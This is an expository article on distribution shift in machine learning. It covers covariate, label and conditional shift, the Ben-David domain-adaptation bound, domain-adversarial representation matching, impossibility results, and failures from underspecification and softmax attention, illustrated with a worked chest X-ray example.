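# Why models trained on one data distribution fail on another, and how source and target networks are compared to locate the cause

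## Source domain, target domain and the ways their statistics can differ

A classifier learns from examples with known answers, and people then use it on new inputs without known answers. Its score on held-out examples is a fair guide to its later performance only if the new inputs come from the same distribution, and often they do not. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, describe a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Calibration, vendor and acquisition protocol all affect how the images look, so a system trained on scans from other machines does worse on the new ones. The same problem occurs with text, because people use different words to praise a book and to praise an electronic gadget.

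A model trained on data from one setting can fail in another. Researchers call this problem distribution shift or dataset shift. One way to look for the cause is to train a second network on data from the new setting and compare it with the first. This comparison requires exact terms for the two settings, the two networks and the ways the settings can differ.

### Domains, networks and risk

Kouw and Loog define a domain as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible labels and a probability distribution $p(x, y)$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The source domain S, with distribution $p_S(x, y)$, supplies the labelled training data. The target domain T, with distribution $p_T(x, y)$, is where people use the network, and it has few or no labels available. Both domains have the same possible inputs and labels, but their probability distributions differ.

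An input does not always determine its label. For example, two patients can have indistinguishable X-rays when only one of them has pneumonia. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also allows for this, and criticises older theory for assuming that each input has exactly one correct label, which rules out label noise and unrecorded causes.

A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The risk of a network $f$ on the source domain is its expected loss there,

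$$R_S(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\,[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

and $R_T(f)$ is the same quantity under $p_T$. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody knows $p_S$ itself, so training minimises the average loss over a sample of $n$ labelled source examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$, in the hope that the average is close to $R_S(f)$. The target distribution appears nowhere in this procedure.

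The networks are chains of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. This result, a vector of activations, is the layer's representation of the input, and the last layer turns its representation into a score for each class. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss. The error rate cannot guide these steps because it does not change when the weights change by a tiny amount, so training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the right label a low probability.

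The source network, $f_S$, is trained only on source data. The target network, $f_T$, is trained on target data, starting either from random weights or from the weights of $f_S$. The second option is called fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network on new data from its existing weights. Researchers routinely fine-tune networks even without a second domain in mind. For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, took a network trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays. Freezing means keeping some of the weights fixed while training the rest. If one freezes the early layers of $f_S$ and fine-tunes the last one on target data, any improvement has to come from the last layer.

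Evaluating two networks on two domains gives four risks. Two differences between these risks recur: the performance drop, $R_T(f_S) - R_S(f_S)$, and the excess target error, $R_T(f_S) - R_T(f_T)$.

Notation varies between papers and can mislead. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses P and Q for the source and target distributions. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does the same but uses S for a third distribution, of inputs common to both. In *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), P is the source distribution while Q is the source *network*. *TRACE* also reverses the direction of the comparison. It examines what happens to Hospital A's patients when a network trained on Hospital B's new scanners replaces the old one, which is $R_S(f_T) - R_S(f_S)$ in the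 present notation.

### The data each comparison needs

Target labels are usually scarce, which limits what an analyst can compare between domains. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, note that images arriving after deployment come without confirmed diagnoses, which makes a model's performance on them difficult or impossible to assess. Cai and colleagues consider an intermediate case, in which an analyst has enough labelled target data to evaluate a model but too little to train one.

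| What one compares or changes | Networks | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| Error of $f_S$ on the two domains | $f_S$ | labelled |
| Errors of $f_S$ and $f_T$ on the target | both | labelled |
| Share of the drop due to each change in the data | $f_S$ | labelled, in general |
| Predictions of the two networks | both | unlabelled to find disagreements; labelled to see which network is right |
| Internal representations | both | unlabelled |
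| Parts of a network, by freezing and retraining | $f_S$ | labelled |
| Parts of two networks, by exchange | both | labelled, to measure the effect |
| Individual learned features | both | unlabelled |

The unlabelled rows save labelling effort only if $f_T$ already exists, because training it requires labelled target data. Once it exists, inputs alone are enough for some comparisons. Anjidani and colleagues, for instance, measure how far apart two networks are by the average distance between their outputs on the target inputs, which requires no labels.

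Research on domain adaptation assumes that some target data, typically unlabelled, is available during adaptation. Research on domain generalisation assumes none and, as *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes it, relies instead on knowing which of several training environments each example came from.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Any joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

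$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

The standard names for shifts record which factor changes and which stays put.

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ with $p(y \mid x)$ fixed. The inputs are distributed differently, but the same input has the same label probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian should still be labelled as a pedestrian. A network that had learned $p(y \mid x)$ perfectly would need no correction, because the best possible answer for each input is unchanged. Real networks learn $p(y \mid x)$ from their training data, and Castro and colleagues point out that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from that data.

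Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed, so the classes occur in different proportions but each class looks the same. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients because more of them have pneumonia, though the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. With pneumonia at 0.1%, a coughing patient has it with probability of about 0.8%. With pneumonia at 5%, the figure is about 30%. So label shift normally changes $p(y \mid x)$ as well, even though nothing about the disease has changed. (The exception, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes, is a label that the input fully determines; covariate shift and label shift can then both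 hold.)

Label shift has its own name because one can correct for it without target labels. Say the classifier flags 90% of pneumonia cases and 5% of everyone else on held-out source data. Under label shift, those two rates are the same on target data. If the classifier now flags 9.25% of target patients, the true share $\pi$ satisfies $0.9\pi + 0.05(1-\pi) = 0.0925$, which gives $\pi = 5\%$. Lipton and colleagues' method is this calculation for any number of classes. It works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as the predictions distinguish the classes at all, but it depends on the label shift assumption. Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible without some assumption about what the two domains share.

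Conditional shift, also called concept shift, means that the same input has different label probabilities in the two domains: $p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x)$. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of the everyday word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a translation system would have to choose different words in different places. Kouw and Loog cite a medical example in which a prognosis model learns to predict "complications" and the hospital later broadens the definition. Unlabelled target data cannot in general correct this shift, because estimating $p(y \mid x)$ requires inputs observed together with their labels.

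The meaning of "conditional shift" also varies. *TAFFY* (2026) uses it for a change in $p(x \mid y)$ with the class proportions fixed, and Castro and colleagues relate it to a disease that appears differently in the anatomy. Below, it always means a change in $p(y \mid x)$.

Which assumption is plausible often depends on whether the image causes the label. Castro and colleagues propose asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the disease causes both the result and the look of the lesion, so label shift is a natural candidate. A tumour outline that a radiologist drew on the scan would change, so the image causes the label. In that case, one expects covariate shift if only the patients differ, and conditional shift if the radiologists at another centre follow other rules for drawing outlines. Applying the test requires some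 knowledge of how the data were produced. For example, a label extracted from a radiologist's report may reflect the image or a blood test that the radiologist had also seen.

### One change, two descriptions

The kind of shift between two domains depends partly on which variables are included in the data. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and left education out of the inputs. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and they attributed a substantial part of the loss to a change in $p(y \mid x)$.

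Whether the same two populations differ by covariate shift or conditional shift can depend on which features the data include. Suppose that in both states 80% of people with a degree and 50% of people without one have a job, and that 20% of West Virginians and 40% of Marylanders of a given age and sex have a degree. If the data include education, $p(y \mid x)$ is identical in the two states and only the mix of people differs, which is covariate shift. If the data omit education, a person of that age and sex has a job with probability 56% in West Virginia and 62% in Maryland, which is conditional shift.

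When Cai and colleagues restored the education column they had removed and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. They knew which variable was missing, but an analyst with a real failure has to guess, and there may be several. Reddy and colleagues show that if an unrecorded variable influences both inputs and labels, a change in its distribution can alter $p(x)$, $p(y)$, $p(x \mid y)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ all at once. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) shows that correcting for either covariate shift or label shift in such a case still leaves an error.

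### The X-ray example

Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify, from the image alone, which hospital system an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of test images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. One clue was the small metal token that radiology technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, which differs between hospitals, though most other regions of the image also sufficed. In their data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled with pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so recognising the hospital helps a lot in predicting the diagnosis.

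To isolate the effect of unequal pneumonia rates, researchers trained networks on equal-sized sets of chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image without it. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third system in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana scores are rough estimates because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases. Not all chest X-ray networks fail on images from a new hospital. The eight in *CheXternal* (2021), trained on Stanford images, performed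 comparably to radiologists or better on images from the NIH.

A simplified version of this situation can be solved by hand. Pneumonia and healthy X-rays are equally common in both domains. Each image has two cues, a hospital marker and a visible finding in the lung, and each cue points to one class or the other, so there are four kinds of image. The cues are independent given the class. The marker matches the label in 90% of source images and 50% of target images, while the finding matches it in 80% of images in both domains.

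| Marker points to | Finding points to | Share of source images | Share of target images | Probability of pneumonia, source | Probability of pneumonia, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | pneumonia | 37% | 25% | 97% | 80% |
| pneumonia | healthy | 13% | 25% | 69% | 20% |
| healthy | pneumonia | 13% | 25% | 31% | 80% |
| healthy | healthy | 37% | 25% | 3% | 20% |

The second row shows how the entries are calculated. Of all source images, a fraction $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.09$ have a pneumonia marker and a healthy-looking lung and come from pneumonia patients, while $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.04$ have the same features but come from healthy patients. Images with these features therefore make up 13% of the source, and $0.09 / 0.13$, or 69%, of them come from pneumonia patients.

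The best rule picks the more likely class in each row. On the source, that is always the class the marker indicates, even when the finding disagrees. Following the marker is right 90% of the time on the source but 50% of the time on the target, no better than chance. On the target, the best rule always follows the finding, which is right 80% of the time on both domains. A source network that has learned its task as well as possible will therefore misclassify half the target images, even though the same two cues allow an error rate of only 20%.

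By the definitions above, this is a conditional shift, since the probability of pneumonia for an image with a pneumonia marker and a clear lung falls from 69% to 20%. It is not a label shift, because each class still makes up half the data and only the frequency of each marker within a class changes. The input distribution also changes, since the two cues agree in 74% of source images and 50% of target images. Cai and colleagues remark that real shifts mix changes in $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$, as this toy example does. *Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019) used a nearly identical setup with Amazon reviews, taking 80% positive reviews from one dataset and 20% from another for the source, and half from each for the target.

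Unlabelled target images are enough to show that something has changed, because we can count how often the cues agree, but they don't show what changed. Suppose that in a different target the marker still matches the label 90% of the time, but the *finding* now matches it only 50% of the time. The four kinds of image would again each make up 25% of the total, so the unlabelled data would look exactly the same, but the best rule would now be to follow the marker. Telling the two targets apart requires target labels or a network trained on them.

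## How much of the target error the shift explains

The complaint that a model fails on the target has two meanings: the source network does worse there than on the source (the performance drop), or worse than a network trained on target data (the excess target error). Adding and subtracting $R_T(f_T)$ shows how they are related:

$$R_T(f_S) - R_S(f_S) = \big[R_T(f_S) - R_T(f_T)\big] + \big[R_T(f_T) - R_S(f_S)\big].$$

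The last bracket compares each network on its own domain, so it reflects how hard each domain is. In the X-ray example, $f_S$ relies on the hospital marker, and its error rises from 10% on the source to 50% on the target. $f_T$ relies on the finding in the lung and has an error of 20% on the target. Of the 40-point increase, 30 points are excess target error. The other 10 points would remain even with the right training data, because the target has no cue as reliable as the marker was on the source.

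Without a target network as a reference, the drop in accuracy can overstate or understate the excess target error. Suppose the new hospital's scanner blurs every image, so that the marker matches the label in 60% of target images and the finding matches it in 55%. The source network's error rises from 10% to 40%. A network trained on the target would also follow the marker and be wrong 40% of the time, so the drop is 30 points but the excess target error is zero. Paying for target labels and retraining would not reduce the error.

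Now suppose the marker matches the label in 80% of images at both hospitals, but the finding matches it in 70% at the old hospital and 98% at the new one, because the new hospital has a sharper scanner. The source network follows the marker, so it is wrong on 20% of images at both hospitals. Its accuracy drop is zero, yet a target network would be wrong on only 2% of the new hospital's images by following the finding.

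The split is reliable only if the reference network $f_T$ is well trained. If the target network in the X-ray example had been trained on so few labelled images that it misclassified 35% of the target, the same 40 points would divide into 15 and 25, and some of the error attributed to the target's difficulty would actually come from a shortage of data. A badly trained $f_T$ can even make the excess negative.

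Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, derive an exact version of the split for the best possible predictors on top of a given representation. With cross-entropy as the loss, the excess target error equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, over target inputs, between the target's label probabilities and the source's. This divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. So if the label probabilities given the representation have not changed, an ideal source predictor has no excess target error, and whatever drop it shows comes from the target being harder. (They also divide the remainder by type of change in the data.)

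### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Measuring either quantity takes target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when one can expect a source-trained classifier to do well on the target, and answered with an upper bound on its target error. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that a learning method can choose from, such as all the functions that one network architecture can compute with different weights. For two-class problems and every rule $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

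$$R_T(f) \;\le\; R_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d(S,T)$ depends only on inputs. Write $D_S(f,g)$ for the share of source inputs on which two rules $f$ and $g$ give different answers, and $D_T(f,g)$ for the share of target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these shares that any pair of rules can produce:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) = \max_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}} \big|D_S(f,g) - D_T(f,g)\big|.$$

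The joint error $\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[R_S(h) + R_T(h)]$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve, so it is small only if one rule works well on both domains. Some papers define the divergence without the factor of 2 and then omit the ½ from the bound.

The proof needs nothing beyond counting errors. Let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves the joint error. If $f$ gets a target input wrong, then either $f$ and $h^*$ disagree on it, or they agree and $h^*$ is wrong too. Hence

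$$R_T(f) \le D_T(f,h^*) + R_T(h^*).$$

By the definition of the divergence, $f$ and $h^*$ cannot disagree much more often on the target than on the source:

$$D_T(f,h^*) \le D_S(f,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T).$$

And whenever $f$ and $h^*$ disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong:

$$D_S(f,h^*) \le R_S(f) + R_S(h^*).$$

Putting the three lines together gives $R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \tfrac12 d(S,T) + R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*)$, and the last two terms are $\lambda$.

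For the X-ray example, let $\mathcal{H}$ contain just the rules "follow the marker" and "follow the finding". They disagree on 26% of source images and 50% of target images, so half the divergence is 0.24. The marker rule's errors on the two domains sum to 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 and the finding rule's to 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, so the joint error is 0.40. For the marker rule the bound is

$$0.10 + 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.74,$$

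against a true target error of 0.50. Adding the other fourteen rules that one can build from two cues changes none of these numbers.

The gap of 0.24 between the bound and the true error comes from double counting. On the target, the first inequality adds the fraction of images on which the cues disagree (0.50) to the fraction on which the finding is wrong (0.20). In 10% of target images, the finding is wrong and the marker is right. These images are included in both fractions even though the marker rule classifies them correctly, which adds 0.20 to the bound. The remaining 0.04 comes from the 2% of source images on which both cues are wrong. The rules agree on these images, but the last inequality counts two errors for each.

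For the finding rule, the bound is 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.84, although the rule's true target error is 0.20. The divergence and the joint error are the same for every rule in $\mathcal{H}$, so the bound ranks rules by source error alone. Here it is smaller for the rule with the higher target error. The bound therefore adds nothing to the source scores when someone is choosing between two networks for a new domain.

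### What one can compute

Ben-David and colleagues estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. In the simplest version, half the divergence is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's two error rates. In the X-ray example, the best such classifier labels an image "target" when the cues disagree. It is wrong on 26% of source images and 50% of target images, so half the divergence is again 1 − (0.26 + 0.50) = 0.24.

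Real images contain far more than two cues. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital system behind almost every X-ray. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains a rule that separates two such hospital systems this well, and also a rule that gives the same answer for every image, half the divergence between the two systems is close to 1. The bound is then vacuous, meaning that it doesn't rule out even a target error of 100%. Adding rules to $\mathcal{H}$ can lower the joint error, but it can't lower the divergence and may raise it.

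The joint error is even harder to estimate, because it requires target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists some two dozen families of bounds, and about two thirds of them still contain a term that can't be estimated from the available data. The joint error also mixes real conflict between the domains with ordinary label noise. If there were no shift and the target were an exact copy of the source, the marker rule would have an error of 0.10 on both, so the joint error would be 0.20 and the bound would be 0.30, three times the true target error.

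*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by replacing the joint error with the average difference between the two domains' label probabilities. The average is taken over source inputs or target inputs, whichever gives the smaller value. In the X-ray example it is 0.26, and the bound falls from 0.74 to 0.60. When the domains are identical, the bound equals the source error. Computing the bound still requires target labels.

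A bound on total target error does not directly limit the excess. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, applies a closely related bound twice to get one that does. The same step works here. If $f_S$ has the lowest source error in $\mathcal{H}$, then $R_S(f_S) \le R_S(f_T)$, and the bound with the domains swapped gives $R_S(f_T) \le R_T(f_T) + \tfrac12 d(S,T) + \lambda$. Substituting this into the original bound yields

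$$R_T(f_S) - R_T(f_T) \le d(S,T) + 2\lambda.$$

In the X-ray example the right-hand side is 0.48 + 0.80 = 1.28, and the actual excess is 0.30.

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification with deep networks and found all of them vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the terms that allow for finite samples. Combining the bounds with PAC-Bayes, a newer style of analysis that uses the data to concentrate on a narrower range of networks, tightened them greatly. The 2010 bound is therefore more useful for identifying possible sources of target error than for estimating its size.

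### Matching the representations

Only two terms in that list, source error and divergence, can be measured without target labels, so many researchers have trained networks to make both small. A domain-adversarial network has shared layers that turn an input into a representation, a classifier that predicts the label from it, and another classifier that predicts the domain. Training adjusts the domain classifier to tell source from target, and adjusts the shared layers to make that harder while keeping the label predictions accurate on the source. If this works, the two domains' representations have the same distribution and the divergence between them is close to zero.

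The target error can still be high when the source error is low and the representations match across domains. In the X-ray example, half the images in each domain have a marker that points to pneumonia, so a representation that keeps only the marker matches perfectly, as does one that keeps only the finding. Choosing between them by source error selects the marker, which is no better than chance on the target. The match removed 0.24 from the bound, but discarding the finding raised the joint error from 0.40 to 0.60.

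*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a starker case. Inputs are points in a square, labelled 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points fill the other two. A representation that keeps only the horizontal position has the same distribution in both domains, since the points are spread evenly from left to right in each. The rule "left means 1" then makes no errors on the source but gets every target point wrong. A representation that keeps only the vertical position allows a rule that is right on every point in both domains. Because both representations match the domains perfectly and allow zero source error, source labels and unlabelled target points can't show which one will work on the target.

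In this example the label depends on position in the same way in both domains, so the original inputs satisfy covariate shift. That no longer holds if only the horizontal position is kept, because "left" means 1 in one domain and 0 in the other. Leaving the education column out of the census data had the same effect. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting rules to a learned representation can never lower the joint error and may raise it, and the training objective does not measure the increase.

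Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which a lower source error guarantees a higher target error. The source is the interval from −1 to 0, with label 1 in its right half, and the target is the interval from 1 to 2, with label 1 in its left half. A rule that assigns label 1 only between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either. The representation then shifts the source up by 1 and the target down by 1, so that both cover the interval from 0 to 1 and match perfectly. Every point in that interval now has opposite labels in the two domains, so any rule is wrong about each point in exactly one domain. The source and target errors therefore always sum to 1, which raises the joint error from 0 to 1.

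These constructions are artificial, but one version of the problem is common in practice. If the representations match exactly, the network gives each answer equally often in both domains. When the true proportions of the classes differ, some of those answers must be wrong. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Whenever the labels differ between the domains by at least as much as the representations do,

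$$R_S(f) + R_T(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{representations})\Big)^2.$$

For the two pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% and 1.2%, and perfectly matched representations, this formula gives a combined error of at least 8 points. With only two classes, direct counting gives a higher bound. Perfectly matched representations make a network flag the same share $q$ of patients at both hospitals, so its error is at least $|q - 0.342|$ at one and $|q - 0.012|$ at the other. These sum to at least 33 points, which rules out a low combined error. Equal class proportions make the lower bound zero but don't guarantee a low error, since the two intervals also have equal proportions.

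Zhao and colleagues also trained small domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images that contain the ten digits in different proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. Their theory predicts this pattern, though other problems with long training could also produce it.

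Matching can also discard useful information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that which domain an example comes from may carry information about the label, and that two domains may need different decision rules. In the X-ray example, you can judge whether to trust the marker if you know the hospital.

### Why no algorithm can close the gap by itself

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined whether any algorithm could avoid these problems using labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They considered covariate shift, a small divergence and a small joint error as assumptions. A small divergence and a small joint error are together enough for adaptation to succeed, as the upper bound implies, but covariate shift with only one of them is not.

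Covariate shift and a small divergence do not together guarantee a low target error. For example, 2,000 points could be equally spaced along a line, with the odd-numbered points as the source, all labelled healthy, and the even-numbered points as the target. Each available rule labels points to the left of a cut-off "ill" and points to the right "healthy". Any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so half the divergence is only 0.001. Covariate shift also holds, because no point belongs to both domains and so none can have conflicting labels. But the target points could be all healthy or all ill, and an algorithm receives the same data either way. Any rule it outputs has error rates that sum to 1 across these two cases, so in at least one of them the rule is wrong on at least half the target points.

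A small joint error does not help if the divergence is large. Suppose the target occupies a narrow strip containing 1% of the source data. A rule can label the whole strip either way and change the source error by only about one percentage point, so opposite labellings of the target are both compatible with a small joint error. The same construction makes reweighting fail, a popular correction that gives more influence to source examples resembling target inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives two tasks with the same training data. Reweighting lowers the target error from 1 to almost 0 in one task and raises it from 0 to almost 1 in the other.

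### Assumptions and labels that rescue the inference

The theorems show that successful adaptation depends on more than a good match between source and target data and a good score on the source. Their proofs use labels chosen to make the algorithm fail, and alternating points are an unrealistic model of hospital data, for example. Adaptation often works in practice, so one can try to identify what else it depends on.

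One possible assumption is overlap, meaning that the source has data everywhere the target does. If covariate shift also holds, weighting each source example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ gives an estimate of target risk that becomes exact with enough data. Johansson and colleagues point out that overlap becomes less likely as the number of input dimensions grows, and images have many. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of them can be unlabelled target data. Under conditional shift, the reweighted estimate can be wrong even with overlap. In the X-ray example, all four kinds of image occur in both domains, but reweighting gives a target error of 17% for the marker rule when the true error is 50%.

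Sometimes the domains differ in a way that lets only one representation match. Wu and colleagues modify the square so that all target points lie on its vertical centre line. Horizontal position is then constant on the target but varies on the source, so only vertical position, the correct feature, can match. They give the same explanation for why domain-adversarial training works from plain handwritten digits to the same digits on coloured backgrounds, where digit shape is the only useful signal common to both. This explanation is convincing, but it relies on knowing how the second dataset was made.

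*Euclid's Gift* (2025), which uses geometry problems as a substitute for training on spatial reasoning, omits the joint error term, assuming that some rule will have negligible error on both tasks as models and data grow. If that were true and the divergence were also small, the conclusion would follow. But a more capable class of models can also better distinguish the two domains, which raises the divergence, and more capacity does not remove label noise. In the X-ray example, the joint error stays at 0.40 for any network whose only inputs are the two cues.

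Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, make a more careful assumption and get a bound that one can compute. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the source network on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs as much as possible. If the true labels depart from the network's answers no more sharply than the best critic $c$ does, then

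$$R_T(f_S) \le R_S(f_S) + D_T(f_S,c) - D_S(f_S,c),$$

plus a term for finite samples. This is tighter than the 2010 bound because it concerns one given network, whereas the divergence covers every pair of rules. On eleven image benchmarks, with critics that used the network's final class scores, the bound held in 98.9% of cases for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods. It held in only 75% for networks trained with them. A critic that succeeds is also a way of telling the domains apart, so training that hides the domain removes the evidence of a possible failure while the failure may remain. Critics that used the full representation gave a bound that held every time, but for ordinary networks it missed the true error by 28 points on average instead of 15.

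The assumption fails in the X-ray example. The best critic follows the finding and gives a bound of 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.34, below the true target error of 0.50. No critic that sees only the two cues can do better, because the label probabilities have changed.

If a weak critic misses the largest disagreement, the bound looks tighter but may be false, even when the assumption holds. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, the smooth loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can miss the largest disagreement even with unlimited data. Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss penalises only the probability that the critic gives to the network's own answer on target inputs. It found the larger disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. At very high confidence levels,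 however, bounds from both losses failed more often than those levels allow.

Target labels provide the information needed to resolve what these assumptions leave undetermined. One labelled target point is enough to choose between the two solutions in the square. In the X-ray example, the marker rule would be wrong on about 50 of 100 labelled target images and the finding rule on about 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

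Using the same labels for training takes more care, because the result depends on how much weight they get. Ben-David and colleagues analyse methods that minimise a weighted error, $\alpha R_T(f) + (1-\alpha)R_S(f)$, estimated from labelled samples of both domains. The weighted error is $0.10 + 0.40\alpha$ for the marker rule and 0.20 for the finding rule, so training selects the finding rule only if $\alpha$ is above 0.25. Pooling 100 target images with 1,000 source images implicitly sets $\alpha$ to about 0.09. The marker rule is then wrong on about 14% of the pool and the finding rule on 20%, so training still selects the marker rule.

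## How source training produces a network that fails on the target

In the X-ray example, minimising the source loss directly teaches the network the wrong rule, to follow the hospital marker. Other failures are less direct. The source data may not determine what the function should do for target inputs, or the network may learn to rely on a simple cue when a more reliable one was available. Normalisation layers may adjust target images using the brightness and contrast of source images. And if a label means something else in the target domain, even a network that is perfect on the source gives wrong answers.

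### Missing coverage

Source examples determine a function only in the region they cover. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an epidemic. In a standard model, $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only that difference. Diseases with $\beta = 0.2$, $D = 10$ and with $\beta = 1.1$, $D = 1$ both grow at 10% a day, but the first peaks with 15% of the population ill at once and the second with 0.4%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure.

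A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on the source but differently on other data. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports a test of this in image classifiers, using 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, trained on the photo collection ImageNet with only the random seed changed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not predict its score on corrupted ones. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Part of that increase is expected, because networks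 that are wrong more often have more ways to differ.

The architecture also affects what a network does outside the source range. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) traced one failure to a single operation in transformers, the architecture behind language models. They trained small transformers to classify whether every number in a sequence is positive. The training numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nearly all lay between −3 and 3. The rule is the same for numbers of any size, so testing on larger numbers is a covariate shift. The networks solved the task on numbers from the training distribution, even in sequences much longer than those in training. But when a sequence contained the number 70, a network classified the whole sequence as positive even though it included negative numbers.

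The cause lies in how attention layers combine positions. An attention layer computes a score $z_j$ for each position and takes a weighted average over positions, with weights given by the softmax function:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

These transformers represent a number $x$ as $x$ times a learned vector, so a large number produces a long vector, which can get a very high score. If the highest score exceeds the other $n-1$ scores by at least $\delta$, the position with that score gets a weight of at least $1/(1 + (n-1)e^{-\delta})$. With 40 positions and a gap of 8, that is 98.7%, so the average consists almost entirely of the large number. Training never corrected this because the training data contained almost no numbers that large.

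In a second task, the network saw pairs of $x$ and $ax + b$ and had to predict the output for a new $x$. With all inputs from the training distribution, the mean squared error was 0.00006. Naim and colleagues then drew only the first input from a wider distribution. The error rose to 0.05 when that distribution had a standard deviation of 10, and to 2.20 when it had a standard deviation of 100. The latter is slightly worse than always answering zero, which would give an error of 2.

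Transformers with only attention layers failed in the same way, while networks without attention layers could not learn the tasks. A network given one number at a time classified each as positive or negative without error, even when the numbers were drawn with a standard deviation of 29, so it could still process large numbers. Naim and colleagues then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only polynomially, which lowered the errors considerably.

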